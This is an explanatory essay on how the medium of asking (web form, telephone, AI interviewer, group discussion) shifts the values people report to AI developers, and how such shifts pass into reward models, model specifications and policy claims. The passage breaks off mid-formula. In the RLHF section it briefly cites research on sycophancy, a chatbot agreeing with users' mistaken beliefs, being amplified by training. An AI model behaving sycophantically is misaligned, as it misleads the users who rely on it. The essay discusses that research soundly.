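# How the medium of elicitation changes the values people report to AI developers

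## What a mode effect is, and how AI developers ask people about values

AI developers ask many people how a chatbot should behave. Some have people rank several replies on a web page. Others run surveys, hold interviews in which an AI asks the questions, or bring groups together to discuss a question. The answers go into training data, documents that set out how a model should act, and policy proposals.

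Survey researchers have long known that the medium used to ask a question can change the answer, and they call a difference caused this way a mode effect. The medium, or "mode" in the survey literature, includes how the question and answer are conveyed, who asks, and who is present. In Pew Research Center's experiment *Methods can matter*, two randomly selected groups answered the same 60 questions, one by telephone and the other on the web. Their answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average.

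### What a medium consists of

"Telephone" and "web" each combine several features that are useful to consider separately. People may hear or read the question, and they may speak, type or click their answer. The question may come from a person, an AI or a form that people fill in alone, which survey researchers call self-administered. People may or may not discuss the question before they answer. Someone else may also be able to observe the answer, such as an interviewer, a spouse in the next room or a neighbour in the same discussion group.

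| Exercise | Question | Answer | Who asks | Discussion first | Who can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking replies on a website | read | clicked, with typed reasons | nobody | no | the developer, later |
| Telephone survey | heard | spoken | a person | no | the interviewer, anyone in earshot |
| AI interview in text | read | typed | an AI | no | the developer, later |
| AI interview by voice | heard | spoken | an AI | no | the developer, later; anyone in earshot |
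| Group deliberation | heard and read | spoken, then perhaps a ballot | a facilitator | yes | the other members |

Replacing a telephone survey with a web form changes several things at once, including whether respondents hear a voice, whether they talk to a stranger, and how much privacy they have. If the answers differ, the comparison alone cannot show which change caused the difference. This matters to AI developers because an AI interviewer that speaks keeps the voice but removes the human stranger. They can tell whether a finding from telephone polls applies to such an interviewer only if they know which feature produced it.

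Roberts (2007), in *Mixing modes of data collection in surveys*, reviews several attempts to classify these features. One, by the psychologists Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, groups them by their effect on the respondent: how private the exercise feels, how much mental work it takes and how legitimate it seems. Modes also differ in who sets the pace. *Estimation of unobservable selection effects in on-line surveys through propensity score matching* notes that the interviewer controls the timing and length of a telephone survey, while the respondent controls them on the web.

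### Who answers, and how they answer

Suppose a developer asks whether a chatbot should tell a user bluntly that a business plan is bad. (The example and its numbers are invented.) On a web form, 70% of younger adults and 50% of older adults would say yes. On the phone, to an interviewer who might think them harsh, 60% and 40% would say yes, ten points lower in each group. Younger adults also like web forms more than older adults do, so they make up 80% of the web sample but only 30% of the phone sample. Overall support for bluntness is therefore 66% in the web survey and 46% in the phone survey.

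Ten of those 20 points are a measurement effect, meaning that the same people answer differently by phone than on a web form. If the phone sample had filled in the web form instead, 56% of them would have said yes. The other ten points are a selection effect, meaning that different people took part in each survey. Weighting both samples to the same mix of ages would remove the selection effect but would not change the measurement effect.

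Lück, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement of Demographic Key Indicators?*, treat the mode effect as the sum of the two parts. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, use the term only for the measurement part, so two papers can report different mode effects from the same data. Lück and colleagues also distinguish a mode effect from bias, which is the distance between a survey's result and the truth. A mode effect is the difference between two biases, so it does not show which medium came closer to the truth.

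Random assignment alone does not remove selection, because people can still decline to take part. Lück and colleagues randomly assigned adults in Germany, Croatia and Portugal either to a face-to-face interview or to a design that invited them to a web survey first. In Croatia, 47% of web-first participants had higher education, compared with 35% of face-to-face participants. Adjusting for education, region, age, sex and nationality barely changed the differences in answers between the two groups, which suggests that most of those differences came from measurement rather than selection.

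AI developers' own studies often vary the medium and the sample at the same time. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans online and had earlier used an AI interviewer to question 81,000 users of its chatbot, Claude. Job loss and dependence on AI for thinking were among the top fears both times, which is mildly reassuring. If the results had differed, though, nobody could have told whether the cause was the AI interviewer or the fact that everyone it interviewed already used Claude.

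### Why the same person answers differently

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that one expects others to approve of, as when a patient who rarely flosses tells the dentist that she flosses every day. In the three-country experiment, people reported more happiness and life satisfaction to an interviewer than on the web. Reported opinions can differ too. Roberts cites a study in which people who answered by post expressed more negative attitudes to racial integration and affirmative action than people interviewed face to face. None of this evidence concerns chatbots, but most people can guess the respectable answer to a question about how a chatbot should handle insults or sexual content.

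Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with little thought instead of working out one's view. In a survey, respondents might agree with whatever a statement asserts or tick the same box all the way down the page. The psychologist Jon Krosnick, who developed the theory, expects more satisficing when the task is hard and when respondents lack ability or motivation. Studies differ on which medium produces more of it, so there is no general ranking. Interviewers can explain questions and encourage respondents, which might reduce satisficing. Consistent with this, Lück and colleagues found that web respondents listed fewer people in their social network, and more of them listed nobody, on a 107-word question that required them to type in names. But an experiment by Chang and Krosnick, which *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys* describes, found more satisficing by telephone than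 on the internet.

Answers can also depend on the order of the options. People tend to favour the last option when they hear a list read aloud (a recency effect) and options near the top when they read a printed one (a primacy effect). Roberts reports broad agreement on these directions, but also a shortage of strictly comparable studies. Lück and colleagues looked for both effects and found neither, though only two of their questions suited the test. If a developer's voice interface reads out two replies, participants may favour the second just because it comes second. Reversing the order for half the participants stops that advantage from favouring one reply overall.

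Effort and time pressure overlap with satisficing but are distinct from it. Someone who picks up the phone while cooking gives a shorter answer than they would write on a quiet Sunday, though they may have thought just as hard about it. Typing takes more effort per word than talking, but a person who is talking has someone waiting for the answer. Interview length also matters. Roberts describes one study that found more satisficing by telephone than face to face in interviews of over an hour, and another that found no difference in interviews of about 15 minutes.

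These mechanisms can work against each other. An interviewer keeps respondents from rushing through a hard question, but respondents also want to look good in front of the interviewer. Which medium gets more honest answers therefore depends on the question.

### What developers do with the answers

Preference data are people's ratings or rankings of AI replies. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two replies' scores predicts how often people pick one over the other. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, a reply A with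 score r_A beats a reply B with score r_B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so equal scores mean an even split. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

That last step can enlarge a small shift in the answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who read a warm reply and a blunt one split evenly between them, but 60% choose the warm one when they hear the replies and answer aloud. From the spoken answers, the reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41, in favour of warmth. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of the warm reply by e^(β × gap), where β stands for how hard the developer pushes for reward. A chatbot that starts out giving both replies equally often ends up giving the warm one 60% of the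 time at β = 1, and 88% of the time at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, but the algebra applies to any trait the reward favours. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a newer method, Direct Preference Optimization, learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This method needs no separate reward model, but it still learns from the shifted answers.

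Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent random errors average out as labels accumulate, whereas a consistent bias can persist however much data is collected. They apply this idea to stressed and distressed raters, as a hypothesis to test. The reasoning applies at least as well to the medium, since everyone on a labelling project usually uses the same one. People's answers also vary when the medium stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated the same on-screen comparisons after three days and favoured the same reply only 68% of the time. So if someone types one preference and speaks a different one a few days later, the change is not necessarily a mode effect.

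Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no settled preference on unfamiliar or value-laden questions and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably hold stable preferences between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one. But if they are right about the contested cases, the medium is one of the cues, and there may be no prior opinion for it to distort.

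People's answers also reach models through model specifications, which are developers' written statements of how their models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models towards this public document and tests them against it. Anthropic's counterpart is Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which plays "a crucial role" in training. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked replies on screen and wrote down their reasons. The company turned disagreements with its Model Spec into proposed amendments and adopted some of them. Anthropic has begun conversations with philosophers, clergy, civic leaders and others, and hopes these might inform the constitution.

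A shift in answers affects a proposed rule change differently from a reward score. An amendment is either adopted or rejected, so a few points can decide the outcome, and the resulting rule then covers every conversation to which it applies. OpenAI staff checked the proposals against the company's safety policy and rejected some, but reviewers can only allow for a mode effect they know about. The disagreements in OpenAI's exercise clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. On several of these topics, people might plausibly have ranked the replies differently with an interviewer listening.

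Finally, developers cite survey percentages directly in policy debates. Anthropic presents its survey alongside its own proposals for regulating AI. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 44% included prioritizing safety over growth. This three-point difference is smaller than the average gap between phone and web in Pew's experiment, so another medium might reverse the order. The survey's national margin of error, ±0.6 points, accounts only for sampling, not for the medium.

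### Wording and response format

Question wording and answer format tend to change along with the medium, so their effects are easy to mistake for effects of the medium itself. Roberts reports that the survey methodologist Don Dillman considers such changes among the biggest causes of apparent mode effects. For example, a list of ten options works on a printed card but not over the telephone, so the designer rewrites the question for the telephone. A difference in the answers may then be due to the rewrite rather than the telephone.

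The format of a question can change answers considerably even when the medium stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned them to one of five screen layouts. Everyone read the tweets on a screen and clicked to answer. People who saw both labels on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5% for people who labeled all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language. Models trained on the five sets of labels classified new tweets differently.

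Whether to ask for a rating, a choice or a ranking is also a decision about format. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six such on-screen interfaces in a study of 360 participants. The format matters because people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score, a reversal that Ghafouri and colleagues trace back to experiments in 1971. One Anthropic survey had a version of this problem. It let people name three hopes for AI from a list of 17 but flag as many fears as they liked from a list of 20, and Anthropic warns readers not to compare the two sets of percentages.

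It is hard to switch from text to voice without also changing the task. A developer can have people rank four replies on a screen, but few listeners can hold four spoken replies in mind, so the developer would naturally read out two at a time. If the spoken results then differ from the written ones, the cause could be either the voice or the switch from four replies to two. Having a third group read the replies on a screen two at a time would separate these effects.

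## Deciding which kind of answer to ask for

If a developer runs that third group and finds that people do rank replies differently when they hear them, the developer still has to choose which rankings to use. Researchers can check some survey answers against an outside record, as when they compare the grades graduates report with university files, but no record shows how blunt a person truly wants a chatbot to be. The right medium therefore depends on what the developer wants to measure, and partly on whether people have a view before anyone asks.

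### Whether people hold a view before they answer

Researchers disagree about whether people hold opinions before anyone asks for them. On the measurement account, they do, and a poor medium distorts those opinions. On the construction account, people partly form a view while answering, much like the baseball umpire in a joke the psychologist Paul Slovic borrows in *The Construction of Preference*, who says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". Ghafouri and colleagues favour this second account for contested ratings of AI replies.

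In an influential 1975 version of the measurement account, the political scientist Christopher Achen held that people have "true attitudes" that barely change, and that their answers vary because survey questions are vague. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a rival model with three assumptions. Most people have reasons, or "considerations", for favouring each side of most issues. They answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind is largely a matter of chance, but those they have thought about recently are more likely to. One teacher in their study emphatically wanted more government spending in May, because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts, because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

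Suppose 80% of the considerations in someone's head favour a blunt chatbot. If she answers from one of them at random, she says yes 80% of the time, and the probability that she gives the same answer in two separate interviews is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If three considerations come to mind and she goes with the majority, the probability of matching answers rises to about 0.81. She has a stable leaning, but a single answer is an unreliable measure of it. The medium can also change her answer without making her misreport anything. For instance, hearing a friendly voice might make her think of how criticism hurts.

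### What to expect when two media disagree

If the measurement account is right, at least one of the two media produces wrong answers, and the gap between the answers should shrink as the designer removes sources of error, for example by protecting privacy or averaging several questions on the same topic. If the construction account is right, neither answer has to be a mistake. The gap can remain even when people answer carefully and honestly, and it should be widest among people with mixed feelings.

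The preference reversals that Ghafouri and colleagues trace to 1971 are the classic evidence that preferences are constructed. In one experiment Slovic describes, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. When asked to choose, they split about evenly. When asked for a minimum selling price, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding by adding special incentives and having economists run the experiment, but the reversals persisted. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the money at stake. Although this effect comes from the response format rather than from voice or text, it shows that two reasonable ways of asking can produce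 opposite preferences in the same person.

Zaller and Feldman describe experiments in which earlier questions changed how people with mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important answered later ones. Their answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average, while other people's answers did not change.

The measurement account also has good evidence. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, although it is debatable whether those markets uncovered people's preferences or trained them to be consistent. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reports surprisingly stable policy preferences in panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, which questioned the same people repeatedly. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, accepts that correcting for measurement error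 makes attitudes look substantially more stable and coherent.

In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan analysed Americans' answers to 13 policy questions in two rounds, in January and February 2014. About 14% of the variation reflected a general left–right ideology and 42% reflected stable personal views on particular issues, so a little over half was stable. The other 45% was instability between the two rounds. This is compatible with Zaller and Feldman's account, because someone with a fixed 80/20 mix of considerations also has a stable leaning.

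Even social desirability bias has two possible explanations. In 1986 the *New York Times* found that 37% of black Americans approved of President Reagan, and shortly afterwards the *Washington Post* found 23%. The *Post* had used black interviewers, who told black respondents that the study concerned the attitudes of black Americans. Zaller and Feldman note that in such cases people may knowingly misreport their opinion to avoid embarrassment, or they may be unsure of it and give more weight to whatever the situation brings to mind. A developer would need to know which explanation applies, because a private form should reveal an opinion that people are hiding, but if they are unsure, it will only bring different considerations to mind.

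Both accounts are probably right about different questions. None of this evidence concerns AI, but Lauderdale and colleagues studied prominent political issues and expect less stability on obscure ones. They found that instability accounted for 51% of the variation among people who knew less about politics and 38% among the more knowledgeable. Few people have spent much time thinking about when a chatbot should refuse a request, so it seems safer to assume that they construct their answers to detailed questions like that when asked. Many people may already have a view on broader questions, such as whether a chatbot may lie to its user about money.

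### Four kinds of answer

A first reaction is what someone clicks or says within seconds of getting a reply. It suits defaults for tone, length and layout in a private chat, where users will also react quickly and the result affects nobody else. But quick reactions can reward things people would not endorse. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier research in which people judged assertive replies to be more factual than they were.

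Private conviction is what a person would say if nobody could connect the answer to her. It suits questions that mainly concern her, such as how frankly her own assistant may talk about her drinking. But she may have no conviction to report on an unfamiliar question. A private answer can also express contempt for other people, and it is hard to see why a developer should give that contempt any weight in a rule about how a chatbot treats those people.

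Rules that bind everyone call for something closer to a publicly defensible position, one that people would state openly and justify to those the rule affects. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) offers some support for this, arguing that people use their answers to do more than report beliefs. Someone who falsely claims to have voted may be trying to convey that she is the kind of person who does her civic duty. Social norms rest partly on what people expect others to accept, so what people will say in public helps sustain or weaken a norm. In such cases, the paper argues, "treating social desirability as merely measurement error is itself an error".

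Asking people for answers they can defend risks collecting lip service. Zaller discusses evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give them little weight when they vote. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. He suggests that choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for clean air are nobler. A developer who collects only defensible answers could end up with rules that people praise and then try to get around.

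Judgement after reflection is what someone concludes after hearing the main arguments and working through some hard cases. It suits trade-offs that are new to most participants, such as how an AI agent should weigh its user's instructions against a stranger's interests. It also fits the construction account, because people who form a view during the exercise may as well form it carefully. Slovic and two colleagues made this case for surveys on the value of the environment. They wanted survey designers to work as "architects" rather than "archaeologists".

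People who help others work out their values have a lot of influence over the result. Slovic reports a similar worry about doctors, who help to shape their patients' preferences when they explain the options and so have to avoid dominating them. The same worry applies to a facilitator or an AI interviewer that supplies the arguments. If someone's opinion changes after a discussion, it is an open question who caused the change.

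More thought does not reliably make answers more stable either. Zaller and Feldman had some respondents discuss the ideas in a question before answering it, and asked everyone again a month later. Among the least politically informed, the correlation between the two answers on job guarantees was 0.45 for people who discussed the ideas first and 0.68 for those who answered straight away. The groups are not fully comparable, because only the second had an explicit option to say that the issue did not interest them, which removed many people with weak opinions. Still, Tim Wilson and his colleagues found in separate experiments that explaining their reasons made people's stated attitudes less reliable as predictors. They suggest that people who search for reasons give too little weight to their feelings.

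### Stated priorities and the replies people reward

People's general principles can conflict with their judgements about particular cases even when the medium stays the same. Hegemann and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers its user's email. The user values consistency and has turned down requests for thesis extensions before, so the assistant refuses a student who has had a family emergency, although the user would have granted that extension. Hegemann and colleagues distinguish values, which guide people across situations, from preferences, which rank particular options. They cite a review of 94 papers on AI value alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

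Chen and colleagues examined this gap in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 participants used sliders to state how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in an AI's replies. Each then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven of the qualities and 29,347 replies from 21 models.

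Chen and colleagues estimated how many rating points each feature of a reply was worth, comparing only replies to the same message. They let this weight vary with people's stated priorities:

weight of feature k for person i = β_k + γ_k × S_ik

Here S_ik is how important person i says the matching quality is, relative to her other priorities. If γ_k is positive, people who say they care more about a quality also reward the matching feature more. Chen and colleagues matched each quality with a feature a computer could measure in the text. For safety, they used the number of cautionary phrases. The average γ was only 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Length, which had no slider, added 5.56 points per standard deviation.

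Counting cautionary phrases is a poor way to measure safety, and most of the text features barely tracked what participants themselves perceived, so these results do not show that people don't know what they want. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each quality by how other participants had rated the model behind the reply for that quality. By this measure, people who prized a quality did tend to favour models that others considered strong on it. The average γ was 0.93, and it fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired priorities with the wrong qualities.

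Relative priorities on the sliders still barely predicted how much people rewarded length. Concrete requests were a better guide, since participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, even when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations. Several of these analyses were exploratory, and the typical reply was only 57 words long, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer models.

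Everyone in PRISM read the replies and answered on a screen, so the medium cannot explain the gap between the principles people stated and the replies they preferred. An interview about principles and a web page where people rank particular replies could therefore produce different results even if the medium had no effect.

### Substitutes for a true score

A developer can check whether an opinion lasts by asking the same people again. Zaller and Feldman report that when Americans answered two policy questions in January and June 1980, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In experiments that Simon (2008) describes, people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The developer should therefore wait at least a few days before asking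 again. A third round is useful because two cannot separate random variation from a real change of mind. Stable answers can still be inaccurate, since someone who wants to please an interviewer may give the same polite answer every time.

A developer can also check whether an answer predicts what the person chooses later. This works best for first reactions and private convictions. It is less useful for rules about other people's conversations, because the replies people pick for themselves do not show what they would allow for everyone. It may also need a lot of data. Without knowing anything about a person, Chen and colleagues could correctly predict which of two replies that person would rate higher in 65.8% of cases. Adding the sliders brought no detectable improvement, and the most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points. A better general model, with no personal information,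 added 1.11 points. A developer who ranked media by how well their answers predict choices might find no difference because six conversations per person are too few. People also make the later choices in some medium, which could favour answers collected in the same way.

If a developer wants people's judgement after reflection, the natural check is to ask which answer they endorse. The developer shows people the answers they gave in each medium, lets them consider the arguments, and asks which answer they stand by. This is the most direct of the three checks, but people can be too ready to endorse what they are shown. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people can explain choices they never made. As safeguards, the developer can hide which answer came from which medium and include an answer the person did not give, to see whether they notice.

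None of these checks works well when developers are asking for a position that people can defend in public. A better test might be whether people keep their answer when they have to justify it to someone the rule would affect.

The developer should write down the target, whatever it is, and the check that goes with it before collecting any answers. Once the results from two media are in, it is easy to find a principled reason to prefer the more convenient one. The target also guides the later choice of a reference medium, whose answers serve as the standard when media disagree.

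## Choosing between a human interviewer and a form filled in alone

Once a developer knows what kind of answer it wants, it has to choose between a human interviewer and a form people fill in alone. People tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer than on a form. How much more respectable varies a great deal between questions, and for questions about values it is harder to say which answer is better.

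### Answers that researchers can check

The clearest evidence comes from questions with a known answer. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. They asked about creditable and embarrassing parts of the graduates' academic records, then compared the answers with the university's files. Graduates admitted more on the web than to the interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. For instance, those who had failed a class were more likely to deny it to an interviewer than on the web. Results for the automated system fell in between.

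That middle position is informative because the automated system keeps the voice but removes the person. The difference between phone and web splits into two steps:

phone − web = (phone − automated voice) + (automated voice − web)

In the first step, a recording replaces the interviewer, but the graduate still listens by telephone. In the second, the graduate reads the questions instead of hearing them. If only the human listener mattered, the automated system's results should have matched the web form's, and if only the voice mattered, they should have matched the interviewer's. They matched neither, so both probably contribute. Each step also changes something else, since a recording cannot explain a question and a web form lets people set their own pace.

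Kreuter and her colleagues also found that whether graduates considered a question sensitive depended partly on their own record. Someone who never failed a class has no reason to mind being asked about it. An average over all respondents therefore understates the interviewer's effect on those with something to hide.

### Opinions by telephone and on the web

For opinions, researchers usually have to compare one medium with another. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) gives the full results of the 60-question experiment described earlier, which ran in the summer of 2014 with 3,003 members of Pew's survey panel, all internet users. The median difference between telephone and web responses was 5 percentage points, with a range of 0 to 18.

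The largest difference between phone and web answers was about family life. By phone, 62% of respondents said they were very satisfied with theirs, compared with 44% on the web. Opinions about society also differed, with 62% of phone respondents saying that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination, compared with 48% on the web. This gap was similar among people who thought society should accept homosexuality and people who thought society should discourage it, so it did not come only from respondents hiding their disapproval.

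People also judged politicians more harshly on the web, especially those of the other party. Among Republicans and those leaning Republican, 36% had a "very unfavorable" view of Hillary Clinton by phone and 53% on the web. Among Democrats, the figures for Sarah Palin were 44% and 63%. Favourable ratings changed less, with Clinton's at 57% by phone and 53% on the web. This suggests that people mainly soften their harshest judgements when someone is listening. A developer asking how a chatbot should talk about politicians its users dislike might well see the same pattern.

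Some of the differences arose because the answer options were presented differently. The web form included an option for people who had never heard of a politician or were not sure, while phone interviewers accepted that answer but did not offer it. On the web, 44% gave no rating of Senator Mitch McConnell, compared with 38% by phone.

On many items, phone and web respondents did not differ significantly. They gave similar answers about how happy they were, whether they had volunteered in the past year, whether they trusted other people and how important religion was to them. Their answers were also similar on whether women face a lot of discrimination, whether anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, and whether a person must believe in God to be moral. The same was true of most questions about concrete facts, such as owning a passport or reading a newspaper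 the day before. The item closest to AI was about computers and technology being used to invade privacy. On the web, 26% worried about this "a lot", compared with 22% by phone, a difference small enough to be chance.

Questions about volunteering and religion have fairly obvious respectable answers, so a developer cannot predict a mode effect just by looking for sensitive topics. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright (2026), in *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, gathered 4,113 estimates from 90 experiments and similarly concluded that the effects depend on the item, the media and the population. Larger effects were more common when the media differed in the interviewer's involvement, when people heard the question in one medium and read it in the other, and when the item was sensitive.

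Most of the estimates were below 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. But on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a "small" effect can be as large as ten points, enough to turn a 55% majority into a 45% minority. However, mode effects may be less common than the literature suggests. Silverwood, Wright and colleagues (2025) point out in *Handling survey mode effects* that researchers tend to test questions where they expect an effect, and that some papers report only significant effects.

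### Groups that move in opposite directions

Overall, 54% of Pew's phone respondents said that Black people face a lot of discrimination, compared with 44% of web respondents. Among Black respondents, the share was higher on the web than by phone.

| Question | Respondents | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people face a lot of discrimination | white | 50% | 37% |
| | Black | 71% | 86% |
| Hispanics face a lot of discrimination | Hispanic | 61% | 41% |
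| | Black | 66% | 61% |
| Needed a doctor in the past year but could not afford one | white | 21% | 22% |
| | non-white | 23% | 40% |

Black and white respondents were 21 points apart on discrimination against Black people when surveyed by phone, and 49 points apart on the web. Suppose a developer had only the phone answers and knew that phone respondents as a whole came out ten points higher than web respondents. Subtracting ten points from each group's figure would bring white respondents to 40%, close to their web figure, but Black respondents to 61%, which is 25 points below their web figure and further from it than before the correction. The question about doctors is just as much of a problem, because a phone survey alone would have found almost no racial gap in access to care.

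Pew Research Center suggests that Black respondents may have moderated their answers to keep the conversation with the interviewer comfortable, and that White respondents may have wanted to sound sympathetic. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a study of racial attitudes, helps explain how both could happen. It treats social desirability bias as requiring a wish for approval, a lack of privacy and a clear belief about which answer is desirable. Two groups that differ about which answer is desirable can therefore shade their answers in opposite directions for the same interviewer. However, people asked about their own group do not always shade their answers the same way, since Hispanic respondents reported more discrimination against Hispanics by phone.

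The reversal rests on small samples, roughly 130 Black respondents by phone and 90 on the web. Selection could also explain part of it, because 56% of the Black panel members assigned to the phone took part, compared with 42% of those assigned to the web. But selection probably doesn't explain all of it. If everyone willing to answer on the web would also have answered by phone, such people made up about three quarters of the phone group. For the other quarter alone to lower the figure from 86% on the web to 71% by phone, only about 26% of them could have said that Black people face a lot of discrimination, which seems implausibly low.

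When a developer asks how a chatbot should discuss a religion or a disability, the people most affected are often a small part of the sample. An experiment that reports only the overall mode effect could miss a large effect among these people, or get its direction wrong. The developer needs enough of them answering in each medium to analyze their answers separately.

### Moral attitudes

Hope, Campanelli and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of the Interviewer in Producing Mode Effects*, examine questions closer to the kind an AI developer might ask. In 2009 they randomly assigned adults in Great Britain to a face-to-face interview, a telephone interview or a web form, with identical wording and question order. Their analysis covers 945 internet users. Face to face, 65% agreed that people with serious mental health problems have just as much right as anyone else to live in the respondent's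 neighbourhood, compared with 69% by phone and 44% on the web. For people who had been in prison, the figures were 46%, 51% and 33%.

These differences are much larger than Pew's median, but the rest of the answers leave it uncertain whether the web form uncovered a hidden intolerance. On the mental health statement, the share choosing "neither agree nor disagree" rose from 16% by phone to 31% on the web, while the share who disagreed rose from about 15% to 25%. More than half of the lost agreement therefore went to the middle option. Those people may have felt torn and seen no need to hide it, or they may have clicked the middle because it was easy. Web respondents also chose the middle more often on several bland questions, such as whether they would do a lot of research before a big financial decision (13%, compared with 5% by phone). Some of the shift on the moral question is probably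 satisficing too.

Interviewers can distort answers on neutral topics. By phone, 43% agreed that they would rarely read all the small print before such a decision, compared with 29% on the web. Admitting this isn't flattering, so the difference looks more like a tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out than a wish to look good. That tendency can work against social desirability bias.

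Larger surveys of values also find many differences. *Exploring response differences between face-to-face and web surveys* (Bennink, Moors and Gelissen, 2013) compared the Dutch part of the 2008 European Values Study, a long-running survey of moral, religious and political attitudes, with a web survey conducted at the same time. Answers to 163 of the 256 items differed significantly. Some of those differences may reflect who answered each survey rather than the medium, which makes their causes harder to identify.

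The study's next round allows a better comparison. *The European Values Study 2017* (Luijkx, Jónsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) describes how six countries ran self-administered versions alongside the usual interviews. In Denmark, for example, the national statistics office drew a single sample from the population register and randomly assigned people to an interview or to a form on the web or on paper. A developer planning to ask about religion, family or tolerance could use these data to see which existing questions get similar answers in an interview and on a form.

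### The interviewer's presence and identity

Several experiments suggest that a face-to-face interviewer puts less pressure on people than one on the phone. Roberts and Jäckle (2012), in *Causes of Mode Effects*, analysed an experiment that the European Social Survey ran in Budapest in 2005. Interviewers spoke to 685 people by phone and visited 1,033 others. About half of the people they visited received showcards (printed cards listing the possible answers), and the rest only heard the options. This design separates the effect of seeing the options from the effect of having the interviewer in the room.

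The showcards made no detectable difference to how often people chose the respectable answer across 23 questions, but speaking to the interviewer by phone rather than in person did. Phone respondents chose the respectable answer on 3.5 percentage points more of the questions than people who met an interviewer and saw no cards, a modest effect of less than one question in 23. Roberts and Jäckle judged for themselves which answers were respectable. Almost all the interviewers worked either only by phone or only in person, so differences between the interviewers could have contributed to the effect.

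Roberts and Jäckle cite *Telephone versus Face-to-Face Interviewing of National Probability Samples with Long Questionnaires* (Holbrook, Green and Krosnick, 2003) among the research suggesting that people answer more frankly face to face than by phone. *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (2024) analyses a survey in Jordan in which people generally gave more positive answers to sensitive political questions by phone than face to face. The usual explanation is that people trust a visitor more, because a visitor can show an identity badge and build some rapport, while a caller's identity is hard to check. So a developer should not assume that face-to-face interviews differ from web forms in the same way that phone polls do.

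The interviewer's identity can also matter, as the two polls on President Reagan suggested. Hope and colleagues describe a 1985 comparison in which white Southerners in the United States reportedly gave more truthful answers about Black people to local interviewers in person than to interviewers with northern accents on the phone. Both the accent and the medium changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

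Hope and colleagues also cite the survey methodologists Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione, who expect such effects when the topic relates so directly to the interviewer that some answers might insult or embarrass them. In an AI exercise, the obvious case is an interviewer who works for the developer, since someone who finds the company's chatbot creepy may say so more gently to an employee. Hiring outside interviewers would help. So would assigning interviewers at random and recording who spoke to whom, because the developer could then check whether the answers depend on the interviewer.

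### When more admission means more truth

Survey researchers often assume that the medium with more admissions is the more accurate one. For failed classes this is reasonable, because hardly anyone falsely claims to have failed. Suppose T is the true share of people with some trait, d is the share of those people who deny it, and f is the share of everyone else who claim it. The share who report the trait is then

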